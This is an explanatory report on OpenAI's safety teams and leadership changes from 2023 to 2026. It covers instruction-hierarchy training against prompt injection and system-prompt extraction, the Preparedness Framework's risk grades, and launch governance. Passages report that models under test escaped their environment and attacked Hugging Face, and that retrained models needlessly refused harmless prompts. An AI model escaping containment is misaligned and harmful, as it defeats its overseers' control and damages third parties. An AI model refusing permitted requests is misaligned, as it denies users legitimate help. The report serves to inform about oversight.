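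They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2024. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the biggest gain against attempts to extract the system message. The model also improved by up to 34% on attacks that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks, so it had learned more than how to resist specific attacks. Explaining the ranking in the system message without training the model on it worked much less well.

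Here too, the retrained model needlessly refused more requests than the original did on two sets of harmless prompts, one of which was written to look like jailbreaks. For simplicity, the researchers had also treated every instruction on a website as hostile, although people sometimes want an assistant to follow the steps on a page. The ranking protects the public by helping to keep strangers out of people's inboxes, but it also helps companies keep their system messages secret from their own customers.

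Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working, and prompt injection is still a serious problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls their work the first training-based response to the problem, which it says now appears in nearly every setting where companies use language models. It extends the ranking from three levels to five and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important rule.

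People still did safety work under both methods, but their tasks changed. Staff who might once have rated thousands of answers now wrote rules and looked for mistakes in how models applied them.

### One team and one leader

Weng's farewell note said Safety Systems had more than 80 people when she left, including researchers, engineers and policy experts. She gave no starting figure, so the team's rate of growth is unknown. Kolter's 2026 count of about 200 safety staff is not comparable, because it includes investigators and other groups outside the team.

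Weng took over Preparedness from Mądry in July 2024, and OpenAI promoted her to vice president of research and safety in August. Rafieyan described the Preparedness change as part of a wider effort to consolidate safety research under her, and noted that she sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions for the board.

There is a good case for putting one person in charge of safety work. If a released model gives dangerous answers, the fault may lie in the policy, the training or the monitoring. When three departments handle these separately, each can plausibly blame the others, and the repair may wait until they agree. A single leader can find the fault and assign people to fix it. The teams can also share tools. Rule-based rewards required a content policy, a moderation model to pick out the training prompts, and researchers who could train a chatbot, and Weng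 could draw on most of these. A vice president with 80 staff is also harder for product managers to ignore than the head of a small moderation team.

Gathering safety work into one team risks making it depend too much on the leader. Weng's methods were fairly safe from this because her researchers had published them, and Heidecke, her eventual successor, had worked on both papers. It was harder to hand over her standing with the other executives and her memory of why the team had settled difficult questions as it did.

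Centralising safety work also removed a source of disagreement. While Mądry ran Preparedness, two leaders could reach different conclusions about the same model. From July 2024, both teams reported to Weng, who also sat on the committee that oversaw them. No evidence has emerged that this led to a bad decision, but the arrangement relied on her to be unusually critical of her own work.

At the same time, OpenAI was also mixing safety staff with other employees. After dissolving Superalignment in May 2024, it moved the team's researchers into its main research division. Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would prioritise safety enough, partly because it seemed to give more power directly to Altman. That September, OpenAI announced in *Update on safety and security practices* that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy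 teams for "tighter connections across the company". Weng said more broadly in a 2024 talk for the Chinese video site Bilibili that AI safety was a shared responsibility and not just a job for researchers, according to DataFunTalk's *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript*.

Spreading the work out also has a drawback, which The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* raised in 2026 when it objected that, after a reported break-up of Preparedness, no single team could see the whole picture (OpenAI disputes the report). One team was probably the better choice for the everyday safeguards on ChatGPT, where many people have to work on a policy before it takes effect. The case for a single team is weaker for Preparedness. Its job was to measure dangers that the other team's safeguards might fail to contain, so an independent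 leader there would have been worth some duplicated effort.

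## Aleksander Mądry's reassignment and the later history of the Preparedness post

Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in late 2023 and ran it until July 2024, when the company moved him to research on reasoning. His former post was vacant for most of 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed.

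### What the head of Preparedness did

OpenAI set out the team's duties in the Preparedness Framework of December 18, 2023. Mądry's staff had to design tests of dangerous capabilities and run them before, during and after a model's training, with an extra round whenever its effective computing power more than doubled. They also had to forecast what later models could do, because some precautions, such as tighter security, take a long time to put in place.

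The team had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. It could use the report to recommend safeguards and propose changes to the Framework. The team also managed safety drills and looked for kinds of catastrophe not yet on the list.

The head of Preparedness could not stop a launch. The chief executive or someone he designated made that decision, and the board could reverse it. But the team proposed the risk grades, and OpenAI had promised to take specific steps when a model reached a given grade. A head who made a good case for a high risk grade could therefore commit the company to burdensome steps, if its leaders accepted the evidence.

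### Four categories and four grades

OpenAI tracked four categories of catastrophic risk and graded each one low, medium, high or critical. A low grade meant that the risk was not yet a significant problem. The other grades, in shortened form, were these:

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them, without human help | Does this for flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
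| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing | Persuades as well as someone able to change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
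| Model autonomy | Carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources | Does open-ended research work that would be a real step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

Each model got two grades in each of four categories, one without its safeguards and one with them. OpenAI promised to release a model only if every grade with safeguards was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model whose worst grade with safeguards was high, but not one whose worst grade was critical.

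If a model's grade without safeguards reached high, or OpenAI expected it to, the company also had to protect the model better against theft, since a thief would have no reason to keep the safeguards on. If the grade reached critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative, and its sample scorecard used letters in place of numbers. In one proposed test, biologists with doctorates would write instructions for making a biological agent, some with a search engine and others with a search engine and GPT. The Framework did not specify how large a difference between the groups would count as "meaningfully improved assistance", so the Preparedness team would have to make the first judgement.

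The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed and thought it better than expected, but found it vague in several places and its critical thresholds too high. He also warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements. The high threshold is worrying in the autonomy category, where a model could be rated critical if it was able to escape OpenAI's security, because the company would be too late to prevent an escape if it learned of this ability from one.

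### A model that goes from high to medium

The Framework includes a hypothetical example about persuasion. The team tests a newly trained model and finds that its political messages are as effective as those of someone who can shift opinion across a whole country. The team rates the model high risk and puts the evidence in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI then cannot release the model as it stands and has to guard it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups.

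The Preparedness team then asks other teams for safeguards. The example does not specify any, but elsewhere in the Framework OpenAI mentioned training a model to refuse, removing material from its training data and giving access only to trusted users. The company's leaders approve the plan and the board lets it stand. The team tests the model again with the safeguards on and finds it about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece, which is medium. With the safeguards off, it is still high. If both results hold for the rest of development, and an outside auditor confirms them, OpenAI can release the model. (The Framework adds that this assumes OpenAI can find a qualified auditor.)

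The released model may have kept all of its persuasive ability. The medium grade applies to the model together with its safeguards, and a user with a good enough jailbreak may get something close to the version graded high. OpenAI wanted the team to look for the worst case with the safeguards on as well, but the value of such a test depends on how well the testers try to break them. How long they keep trying depends partly on the head of Preparedness, who could stop after a week of failed attacks or ask for another month and have to defend that request to people trying to meet a launch date.

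If the model's risk rating had fallen only from critical to high, OpenAI could have kept working on it without releasing it.

### July 2024

In mid-July 2024 OpenAI's leaders told employees that Mądry was changing jobs. The Information first reported the move publicly, with a headline saying OpenAI "removes" him. It reported that the internal announcement described his new job, fundamental work on reasoning, as a "bigger role within the research organization". One person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

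CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* confirmed the change through its own sources and reported that OpenAI had removed Mądry from his role. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety.

Sam Altman described the move differently, writing on X on July 23 that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project. He added that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another OpenAI executive, and Weng were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Kaur and Biswas of Reuters reported that a company spokesperson again said Mądry would have a bigger role in research. Mądry did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

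These accounts agree that Mądry stopped running Preparedness and went to work on reasoning, but they differ on whether this was a promotion or a demotion. Altman was probably right that the research mattered, since OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, that September. But Mądry could have been working on a very important project and still have had less power than when he led a team that reported to the board every month. The anonymous reader of the announcement was comparing the two jobs, while Altman was only praising the new one, so both could be right.

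Altman's explanation that OpenAI wanted Mądry for reasoning research shows why Preparedness needed a new head, but not why the team was put under someone who already ran Safety Systems. The phrase about unifying safety work suggests that OpenAI wanted this reorganisation for its own sake, and it fits the consolidation already in progress under Weng.

Much of the daily work passed to Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher The Information reported on. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* later described her as a 2020 Harvard graduate. The field was so new that being four years out of college was not much of a disadvantage in designing tests, but it might have been one in arguing with executives who wanted to ship. For those arguments, the team now depended on Candela and Weng, at least one of whom had another large team to run.

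### The senators' letter

On Monday, July 22, less than a week after the move, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns". They asked what OpenAI was doing to meet its public commitments on safety, how it judged its own progress, and how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. They wanted answers by August 13.

Mądry's reassignment and the senators' letter were probably not directly connected, although CNBC and others reported them together. OpenAI had already moved Mądry when the letter arrived, so the letter could have caused the move only if the company knew it was coming, and no outlet reported that it did. The senators probably did not know about the move, since it was still internal and the lines CNBC quoted from their letter are about OpenAI's commitments in general.

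Both events came during a bad few months for the company's reputation on safety. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in May. In June, a group of current and former employees published an open letter arguing that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments about risks. OpenAI's leaders must have known that replacing the head of Preparedness that summer would attract attention. They may have cared little how it looked, or thought the change too ordinary to postpone.

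OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's reassignment until a reporter had learned of it. Companies seldom announce internal transfers, and nothing in the Framework required OpenAI to announce this one. But OpenAI had presented Preparedness as a main safeguard against catastrophe, and the public learned from a leak who was running it.

### Was Mądry the only one with power?

Nine months later, a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's reassignment was particularly alarming, and that "at a certain point" he was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

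This claim comes from one anonymous source, who did not say when that point was or what being empowered meant. Weng had a large team in July 2024, and the company gave her Mądry's team as well and then promoted her. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment research, was there until August. The claim is therefore wrong about formal positions. It may be right about informal influence, such as whose objections Altman and the research leaders took seriously. A former senior employee would be in a good position to know that, but could also easily exaggerate after a falling-out.

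Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". He had watched this trend while at the company, but he left that spring, before Mądry's reassignment, and had no inside view of that decision.

### Candela's exit and an empty post

Weng left in November 2024, which put Candela in sole charge. In April 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare, and that he was writing code again for the first time in 11 years. His profile already listed him as the "Former Head of Preparedness". OpenAI had announced neither his move nor Mądry's reassignment.

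An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the Framework, published that same day, and would probably remain involved in preparedness. The spokesperson did not name a new head. Several teams now shared the work, each focused on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance.

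Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* gives a later date, July 2025, for Candela's move from the team to lead recruiting. This was probably a second job change, after the internship. Either way, the post had no dedicated permanent head, as SiliconANGLE noted.

Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" even before this arrangement, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. An arrangement like this can work if everyone knows who is doing what, but a head of Preparedness would at least have given employees an obvious person to ask.

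By December 18, 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. That was about a quarter more than the top of the salary range in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an undated advertisement for an ordinary research job on the team. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

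The job's written responsibilities had grown since Mądry's time. In 2023 the team collected recommendations for safeguards from others. According to OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, the new head is "directly responsible" for building and coordinating safeguards as well as tests, although the team is still "small".

Altman's list of problems for the new head included hackers, biological capabilities and AI systems that can improve themselves. According to Rogelberg, Altman also mentioned users' mental health. This was an odd fit for a team OpenAI had set up to deal with catastrophes, but the harm was already happening, and the company was facing several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

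On February 3, 2026, about ten months after Candela moved to healthcare, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness. VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* reports that Altman called Scandinaro the best candidate he had met for the job and said he would sleep better that night. In a post reproduced in StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*, Scandinaro wrote of great potential benefits but also of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

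### Does the team still exist?

That summer, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In July, OpenAI was also merging safety with research under a new vice president, and Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

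In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Scandinaro reportedly moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He said the company's progress called for "more robust" safeguards and the new structure would bring "deeper integration" of safety with model development. One source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not attentive enough.

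On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web had repeated the Financial Times story without asking OpenAI for comment. It added the denial and conceded that it should have asked. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

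The disagreement is over whether the people doing the preparedness work still form a team. Nobody disputes that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior researchers, and the company itself said that they report to Jain. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI stopped testing for catastrophic risks, and apparently no one lost their job.

OpenAI's job pages do not settle whether it disbanded the team. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* both describe "the Preparedness team" in the present tense, but neither has a date, and companies often reuse old text in advertisements. The staff may have kept the name Preparedness but now take instructions from three subject leaders, in which case OpenAI could truthfully say that it has not disbanded the team, and a reporter could reasonably conclude that it has. The spokesperson's statement mentioned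 leaders for each subject but no head of Preparedness, so whatever happened to the team, the post Mądry once held had probably gone or was empty again.

OpenAI had described almost the same arrangement in April 2025, with no single head and the work spread over several teams. Eight months later it was advertising for somebody to make the tests, threat models and safeguards "coherent". This suggests OpenAI had found some drawback in doing without a head, though it did not say so in the advertisement.

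Dividing the work by subject helps because a biologist is better than a generalist at judging biological risk. But OpenAI had warned in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack required hacking skill, which belongs under cybersecurity, and involved models acting where nobody had meant them to, which belongs under autonomy. Jain can consider the two risks together, but she also oversees the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

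Having a dedicated head of Preparedness had not prevented the attack. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had not been running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forecasting what models could do was a central duty of Preparedness under the Framework, and Scandinaro had been in the post for months. It is not publicly known whether he missed the danger or warned about it and was overruled.

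OpenAI responded with new monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It uses about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. OpenAI's delay of Astra that summer closely resembled an example in the 2023 Framework, in which the Preparedness team forecasts a critical grade for hacking and the company stops training until it has better safeguards.

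OpenAI confirmed Astra's critical grade about a month after the reported break-up. This is the best evidence for the company's side of the dispute. Whoever was doing the grading by then, with or without a team, had reached a conclusion about a flagship model that would cost the company money, and OpenAI's leaders had accepted it. They had also decided to rewrite the Framework, most of which still dated from Mądry's time.

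## Lilian Weng's exit and the hand-over of Safety Systems, November 2024

On November 8, 2024, Lilian Weng announced on X that she was leaving OpenAI and posted the farewell note she had written to colleagues. By then she had been a vice president for about three months and had jointly led Mądry's old team for less than four. Her last day was November 15.

Weng wrote that after seven years she felt ready to reset and explore something new. Much of the note described Safety Systems' past work, including its work on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT's voice feature and o1. She wrote that she was proud of the team and very confident it would do well without her. OpenAI thanked her and told TechCrunch that its executives were working on a transition, but did not name a successor.

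She did not criticise the company in her farewell note. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of her career, points out that she did not blame a dispute over safety, OpenAI's management or commercial pressure. This may reflect more than the usual politeness of a farewell note, since some of her colleagues had criticised OpenAI when they left that year.

### The other departures of 2024

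Jan Leike was the bluntest of the leaders who left. He led the Superalignment team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and both left in May. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted him in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

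Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described the departures as people "individually giving up". His count covers people working on future systems, so it probably leaves out most of Weng's staff.

John Schulman, who led alignment research, moved to Anthropic in August. Murati announced her exit on September 25, along with Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a research vice president. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* calls Murati's departure a surprise. Neither she nor Schulman publicly criticised OpenAI's safety work when they left.

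Miles Brundage's departure in October is harder to classify. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave a much milder warning than Leike's, writing that whether the company and the world were on track for AGI depended partly on how safety and security culture developed. He thought recent additions to OpenAI's board were a step in the right direction.

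Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked on AI safety since 2018, resigned from OpenAI within days of Weng's announcement and voiced concerns. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he also wrote that these concerns were not his only reason for leaving and that he had "really enjoyed" his time at the company.

That headline resembles the one Meyer (2024) used for Brundage's departure three weeks earlier, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. By November, journalists already had a story about safety staff leaving OpenAI, and Weng's exit fitted it whether or not she agreed with the critics. DataFunTalk, for instance, reported her resignation together with the transcript of her recent Bilibili talk and other people's broader worries about OpenAI's safety culture.

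OpenAI lost the leaders of Superalignment, alignment research, AGI readiness and Safety Systems in about six months. The number of departures may have mattered more to the company than the reasons for them, since leaders are equally hard to replace whether they leave contented or angry.

### Thinking Machines Lab, and back again

In February 2025 Murati announced a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded with Weng, Schulman, Zoph, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Schulman had spent only about half a year at Anthropic. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026).

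Thinking Machines said it wanted to make advanced AI easier to understand, customise and use. Huxiu notes that the company never published a list of who did what, so it is unclear whether Weng ran safety there or worked on something else. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) could find only one product, a tool called Tinker that helps researchers adapt existing models. Later that year, the company released Inkling, its first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

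Weng's personal blog gives a better idea of her interests. *Why We Think*, from 2025, reviews research on how models get better answers by using more computing power on a question, such as by reasoning in steps and correcting themselves. On July 4, 2026, she published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages what it can see and remember, and checks its work. The essay discusses how better harnesses could help AI systems gradually improve their own ability to do research. Huxiu sensibly warns against treating the essays as a guide to what Thinking Machines was doing.

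She resigned just over three weeks after the second essay. In a note to colleagues, she wrote that she had been ill more often and more severely in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She had tried to take sick leave during the rush to finish Inkling but felt guilty about stopping while everyone else kept going. She had also considered a smaller role at the company but decided it would not suit her. She wrote that she still loved AI and wanted her next job to be more predictable, with a clearer scope, and not as a co-founder. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* quotes Murati's reply, "I'm glad that you're putting your health first."

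A day or two later, OpenAI confirmed that Weng was coming back. Her new job is to lead a team that supports the company's internal research, including recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI).

Commentators disagreed about whether this was the quieter job she had asked for. Ramesh wrote that she was exchanging a founder's endless duties for a specialised role with clearer boundaries. The Next Web wrote that she had wanted a slower pace and got "the fastest problem in the field". OpenAI has not published her hours or the size of her team, so both views are guesses. A hard research problem can still be less exhausting than a start-up, where a co-founder also has to worry about hiring, fundraising and whether the company will survive.

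In her new job, she works on giving models the ability to do research towards improving themselves, which is curious given her history. In 2024 she shared responsibility for Preparedness, whose Framework treated that ability as a sign of high risk. The reports of her return do not mention any responsibility for making it safe, though her experience makes it unlikely that she would ignore the question.

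By then, Thinking Machines had lost four of its six founders. Zoph and Metz had returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, and Tulloch had gone to Meta. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) suggests that many founders of AI companies are researchers at heart, and that the leading labs are building such similar things that it is hard to tell competing from collaborating. On that view, moving from OpenAI to a rival and back is a smaller step than it would be in most industries.

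### Weighing the reasons

Weng's own explanation, that she wanted something new after a long stay, fits her career. She had changed fields about every two years, moving from robotics to applied research and then to Safety Systems. By that pattern she was due for another change, and she had no obvious place left to move within the company. Her 2022 interview with OpenAI also shows the kind of work she enjoyed. She called the Rubik's cube project a "moonshot" and remembered how closely the team had worked together on everything from the simulation to the hardware. As a vice president with more than 80 staff and a share of a second team, she probably did little work of that kind.

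The timing of Weng's exit is hard to explain, because OpenAI had given her more responsibility in July and a promotion in August, and she had accepted both. If she was already tired of the job, she could have refused them or left then. She may have realized how little she wanted the bigger job once she had it, or she may have received a better offer in the autumn.

Murati is the obvious source of such an offer. Weng announced her exit about six weeks after Murati announced hers, and Thinking Machines appeared three months after Weng's last day. Four of its six founders, Murati, Zoph, Schulman and Weng, had left OpenAI between August and November 2024, probably not by coincidence. Murati and Weng also knew each other's work well, since Murati had been managing Willner's old team while Weng was building her own.

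Neither woman has said publicly when they agreed to work together. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, writes that Weng left "to cofound" the new company, but he wrote this in July 2026, when the outcome was known. In November 2024 Weng may have had a firm plan, or only a standing invitation and a wish for a rest. Her stated reason would be true in either case, because starting a laboratory with old colleagues would also be something new. She might not have named the company even if she had a firm plan, since people do not usually name a start-up before its founder announces it.

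The case that she left over a disagreement about safety is much weaker, and rests mostly on the fact that several other safety leaders left the same year, some of them unhappy. Her job would also have put her in the middle of any argument about whether a model was ready. If she had lost such arguments, she might well have told nobody outside OpenAI. The company had dropped its ban on criticism by former staff that spring, so she was probably freer to speak than Willner had been, but a founder trying to win over investors would still have had good reasons to avoid a public quarrel.

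There is no sign that the arguments took place. Former employees have complained anonymously about what happened to Mądry's post, and Leike complained under his own name. No comparable account of Weng's exit, from her or her colleagues, has become public.

Her choice of employer also counts slightly against it. Thinking Machines planned to improve safety by learning from models in real use, which is close to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. Someone who rejected that policy would have fit better at Anthropic or a research institute. But she could have accepted the policy and disliked how OpenAI applied it, for example if she thought the company gave her staff too little time to test models.

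Weng's return to OpenAI is probably the best evidence that she did not leave over safety, since people rarely go back to a company whose conduct they thought dangerous, especially to work on something as risky as self-improving AI. But she returned 20 months after leaving, and she could have changed her mind or decided that OpenAI had changed. Money may also have been a reason. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers were moving to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing, although it did not include Weng among them.

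In July 2026, Weng described a spell of bad health that had lasted seven months. It began around the end of 2025, more than a year after she left OpenAI, so it does not explain that first exit.

Most likely, she was ready for a change and Murati offered her one. Huxiu's summary goes a little further and states flatly that she did not leave OpenAI over a conflict of ideas. The article itself says only that the public information does not support calling her disappointed with OpenAI, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Nothing she is known to have said by late 2026, including her second farewell note, has changed the account she gave in 2024.

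### Johannes Heidecke takes over

OpenAI replaced Weng from within her own team, with Johannes Heidecke, a colleague since 2021 and her co-author on both of the 2024 papers.

Reports differ on how long Heidecke led Safety Systems. According to Zeff, he became its head in 2024, after Weng left, so between mid-November and the end of December. TNW reported in July 2026 that he was leaving "after two years" in the job, which would mean he started in July 2024, when Weng was still there. Both could be right if Weng handed him the daily running of the team when OpenAI gave her the wider job that summer. But TNW relied on Zeff's report and describes Heidecke as Weng's successor, so it most likely rounded 20 months up to two years.

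OpenAI does not seem to have announced Johannes Heidecke's appointment. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), on a Singapore government site, lists him as "Head of Safety Systems" on April 26, 2025.

That listing does not call Heidecke a vice president, and neither do the reports of his departure. Weng had been vice president of research and safety. When OpenAI gave this title to Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, in the reorganisation of July 2026, TNW called the role newly created. TNW apparently overlooked that Weng held it in 2024, an easier mistake to make if nobody had used the title in between. Heidecke therefore probably took over Weng's team without her rank. He may still have had the same access to Altman and the research leaders, since titles are a poor guide to access, but he would have had to earn it from a lower position.

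Heidecke did not immediately take over Weng's share of Preparedness. Candela, who had led it with her, kept it alone. OpenAI put Preparedness and Safety Systems back together about a year later, after Candela had moved on. By December 2025 it was advertising for a head of preparedness inside Safety Systems, and TNW lists preparedness evaluations among the things Heidecke worked on.

The appointment spared Safety Systems a long vacancy like those that followed Willner's exit and, later, Candela's. Weng's last day was only a week after her announcement, so recruiting an outsider would have risked another long vacancy.

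Someone in Heidecke's position can also retain knowledge that Weng could not easily have written down. If a product manager asked to relax the rule on self-harm so that the model refused fewer harmless questions, a newcomer could read the policy and the test results. Heidecke would probably also remember the earlier versions and what had gone wrong with them, and would know which of his researchers to ask about the rest. The staff already knew him, so they had less reason to expect him to drop their projects.

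The disadvantage is that he had helped build the system he was now in charge of. An outsider might have asked on the first day whether the paper on rule-based rewards was right to weight safety and helpfulness equally, but he had co-written the paper and had presumably settled that question before it was published.

Heidecke led Safety Systems for 18 to 20 months, until he left during the July 2026 reorganisation. Weng had led it for about as long, 15 to 20 months, depending on when in 2023 she started. OpenAI again chose an insider, Saachi Jain, this time as interim head.

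## Who could delay or stop a launch, before and after the departures

None of Willner, Mądry and Weng could stop a launch on their own authority, and neither could their successors. Under OpenAI's written rules since December 2023, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board of directors can reverse it. Between 2023 and 2025 the company mainly changed who advised the chief executive and who supervised him.

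The table shows the chain at four dates. The first row is partly inferred, because OpenAI had not yet published rules for these decisions.

| Date | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Safety and policy staff | OpenAI's executives, with clearance from a safety board shared with Microsoft | OpenAI's board of directors |
| December 2023 | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), using the Preparedness team's reports | The chief executive or his designee | The board of directors |
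| September 2024 | As before | As before | The board of directors, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also delay a release |
| April 2025 | The SAG, using reports on capabilities and safeguards | As before | As before |

### The board shared with Microsoft

While Willner was in his post, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up, was supposed to review major models before release. Most of what is publicly known about the board comes from reports that someone bypassed it.

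In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that The New Yorker published in April 2026 and Madhyamam summarised in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version without prior review.

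The other known dispute was inside OpenAI. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Altman claimed in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

In both cases the complaint was that people had skipped the joint board or misreported its decisions, and the joint board is not publicly known to have rejected a model. OpenAI's own directors were poorly placed to provide that check themselves. Toner and Tasha McCauley felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the GPT models were, and the directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add. In November 2023 they used their greatest power and fired Altman, but he was back within five days, so directors who joined later knew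 how badly overruling him could go.

Neither version of the Preparedness Framework mentions the joint board.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

The first Framework, published a month after Altman's return, put the SAG between the safety staff and the executives. When the Preparedness team thought a model had become more dangerous, it sent the SAG a case with supporting evidence. The group assessed the case, and its chair settled any disagreement. The chair then forwarded the case to the executives with suggested next steps and the reasons for them, and copied the board.

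The SAG was a weak check on the executives. They appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year. OpenAI also told the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it safely could, and to recommend a pause only as a last resort. The executives could also decide without the group, so it could not "filibuster".

The SAG had some leverage because executives who rejected its recommendations knew that the directors had already received them, with the evidence. Mądry, the head of Preparedness, had no veto, but ignoring him could be awkward because his team's monthly report went to the board as well as to management. In an emergency, the team could also ask the SAG to hurry.

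The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed some of this leverage. It has no monthly report and does not mention a Preparedness team. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to give the directors the relevant documents without being asked. In 2025 it promised the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, which is useful mainly to directors who already suspect something.

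The SAG gained the final say on whether unclear cases fall under the Framework and the duty to approve the harm scenarios on which the tests are based. Any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details.

OpenAI also changed what the SAG has to decide. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk grade with safeguards was medium or lower. Under the second, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A subordinate can more easily hold an executive to a fixed limit than to a judgment like this. But the old limit depended on repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. If OpenAI is right, the limit offered little protection.

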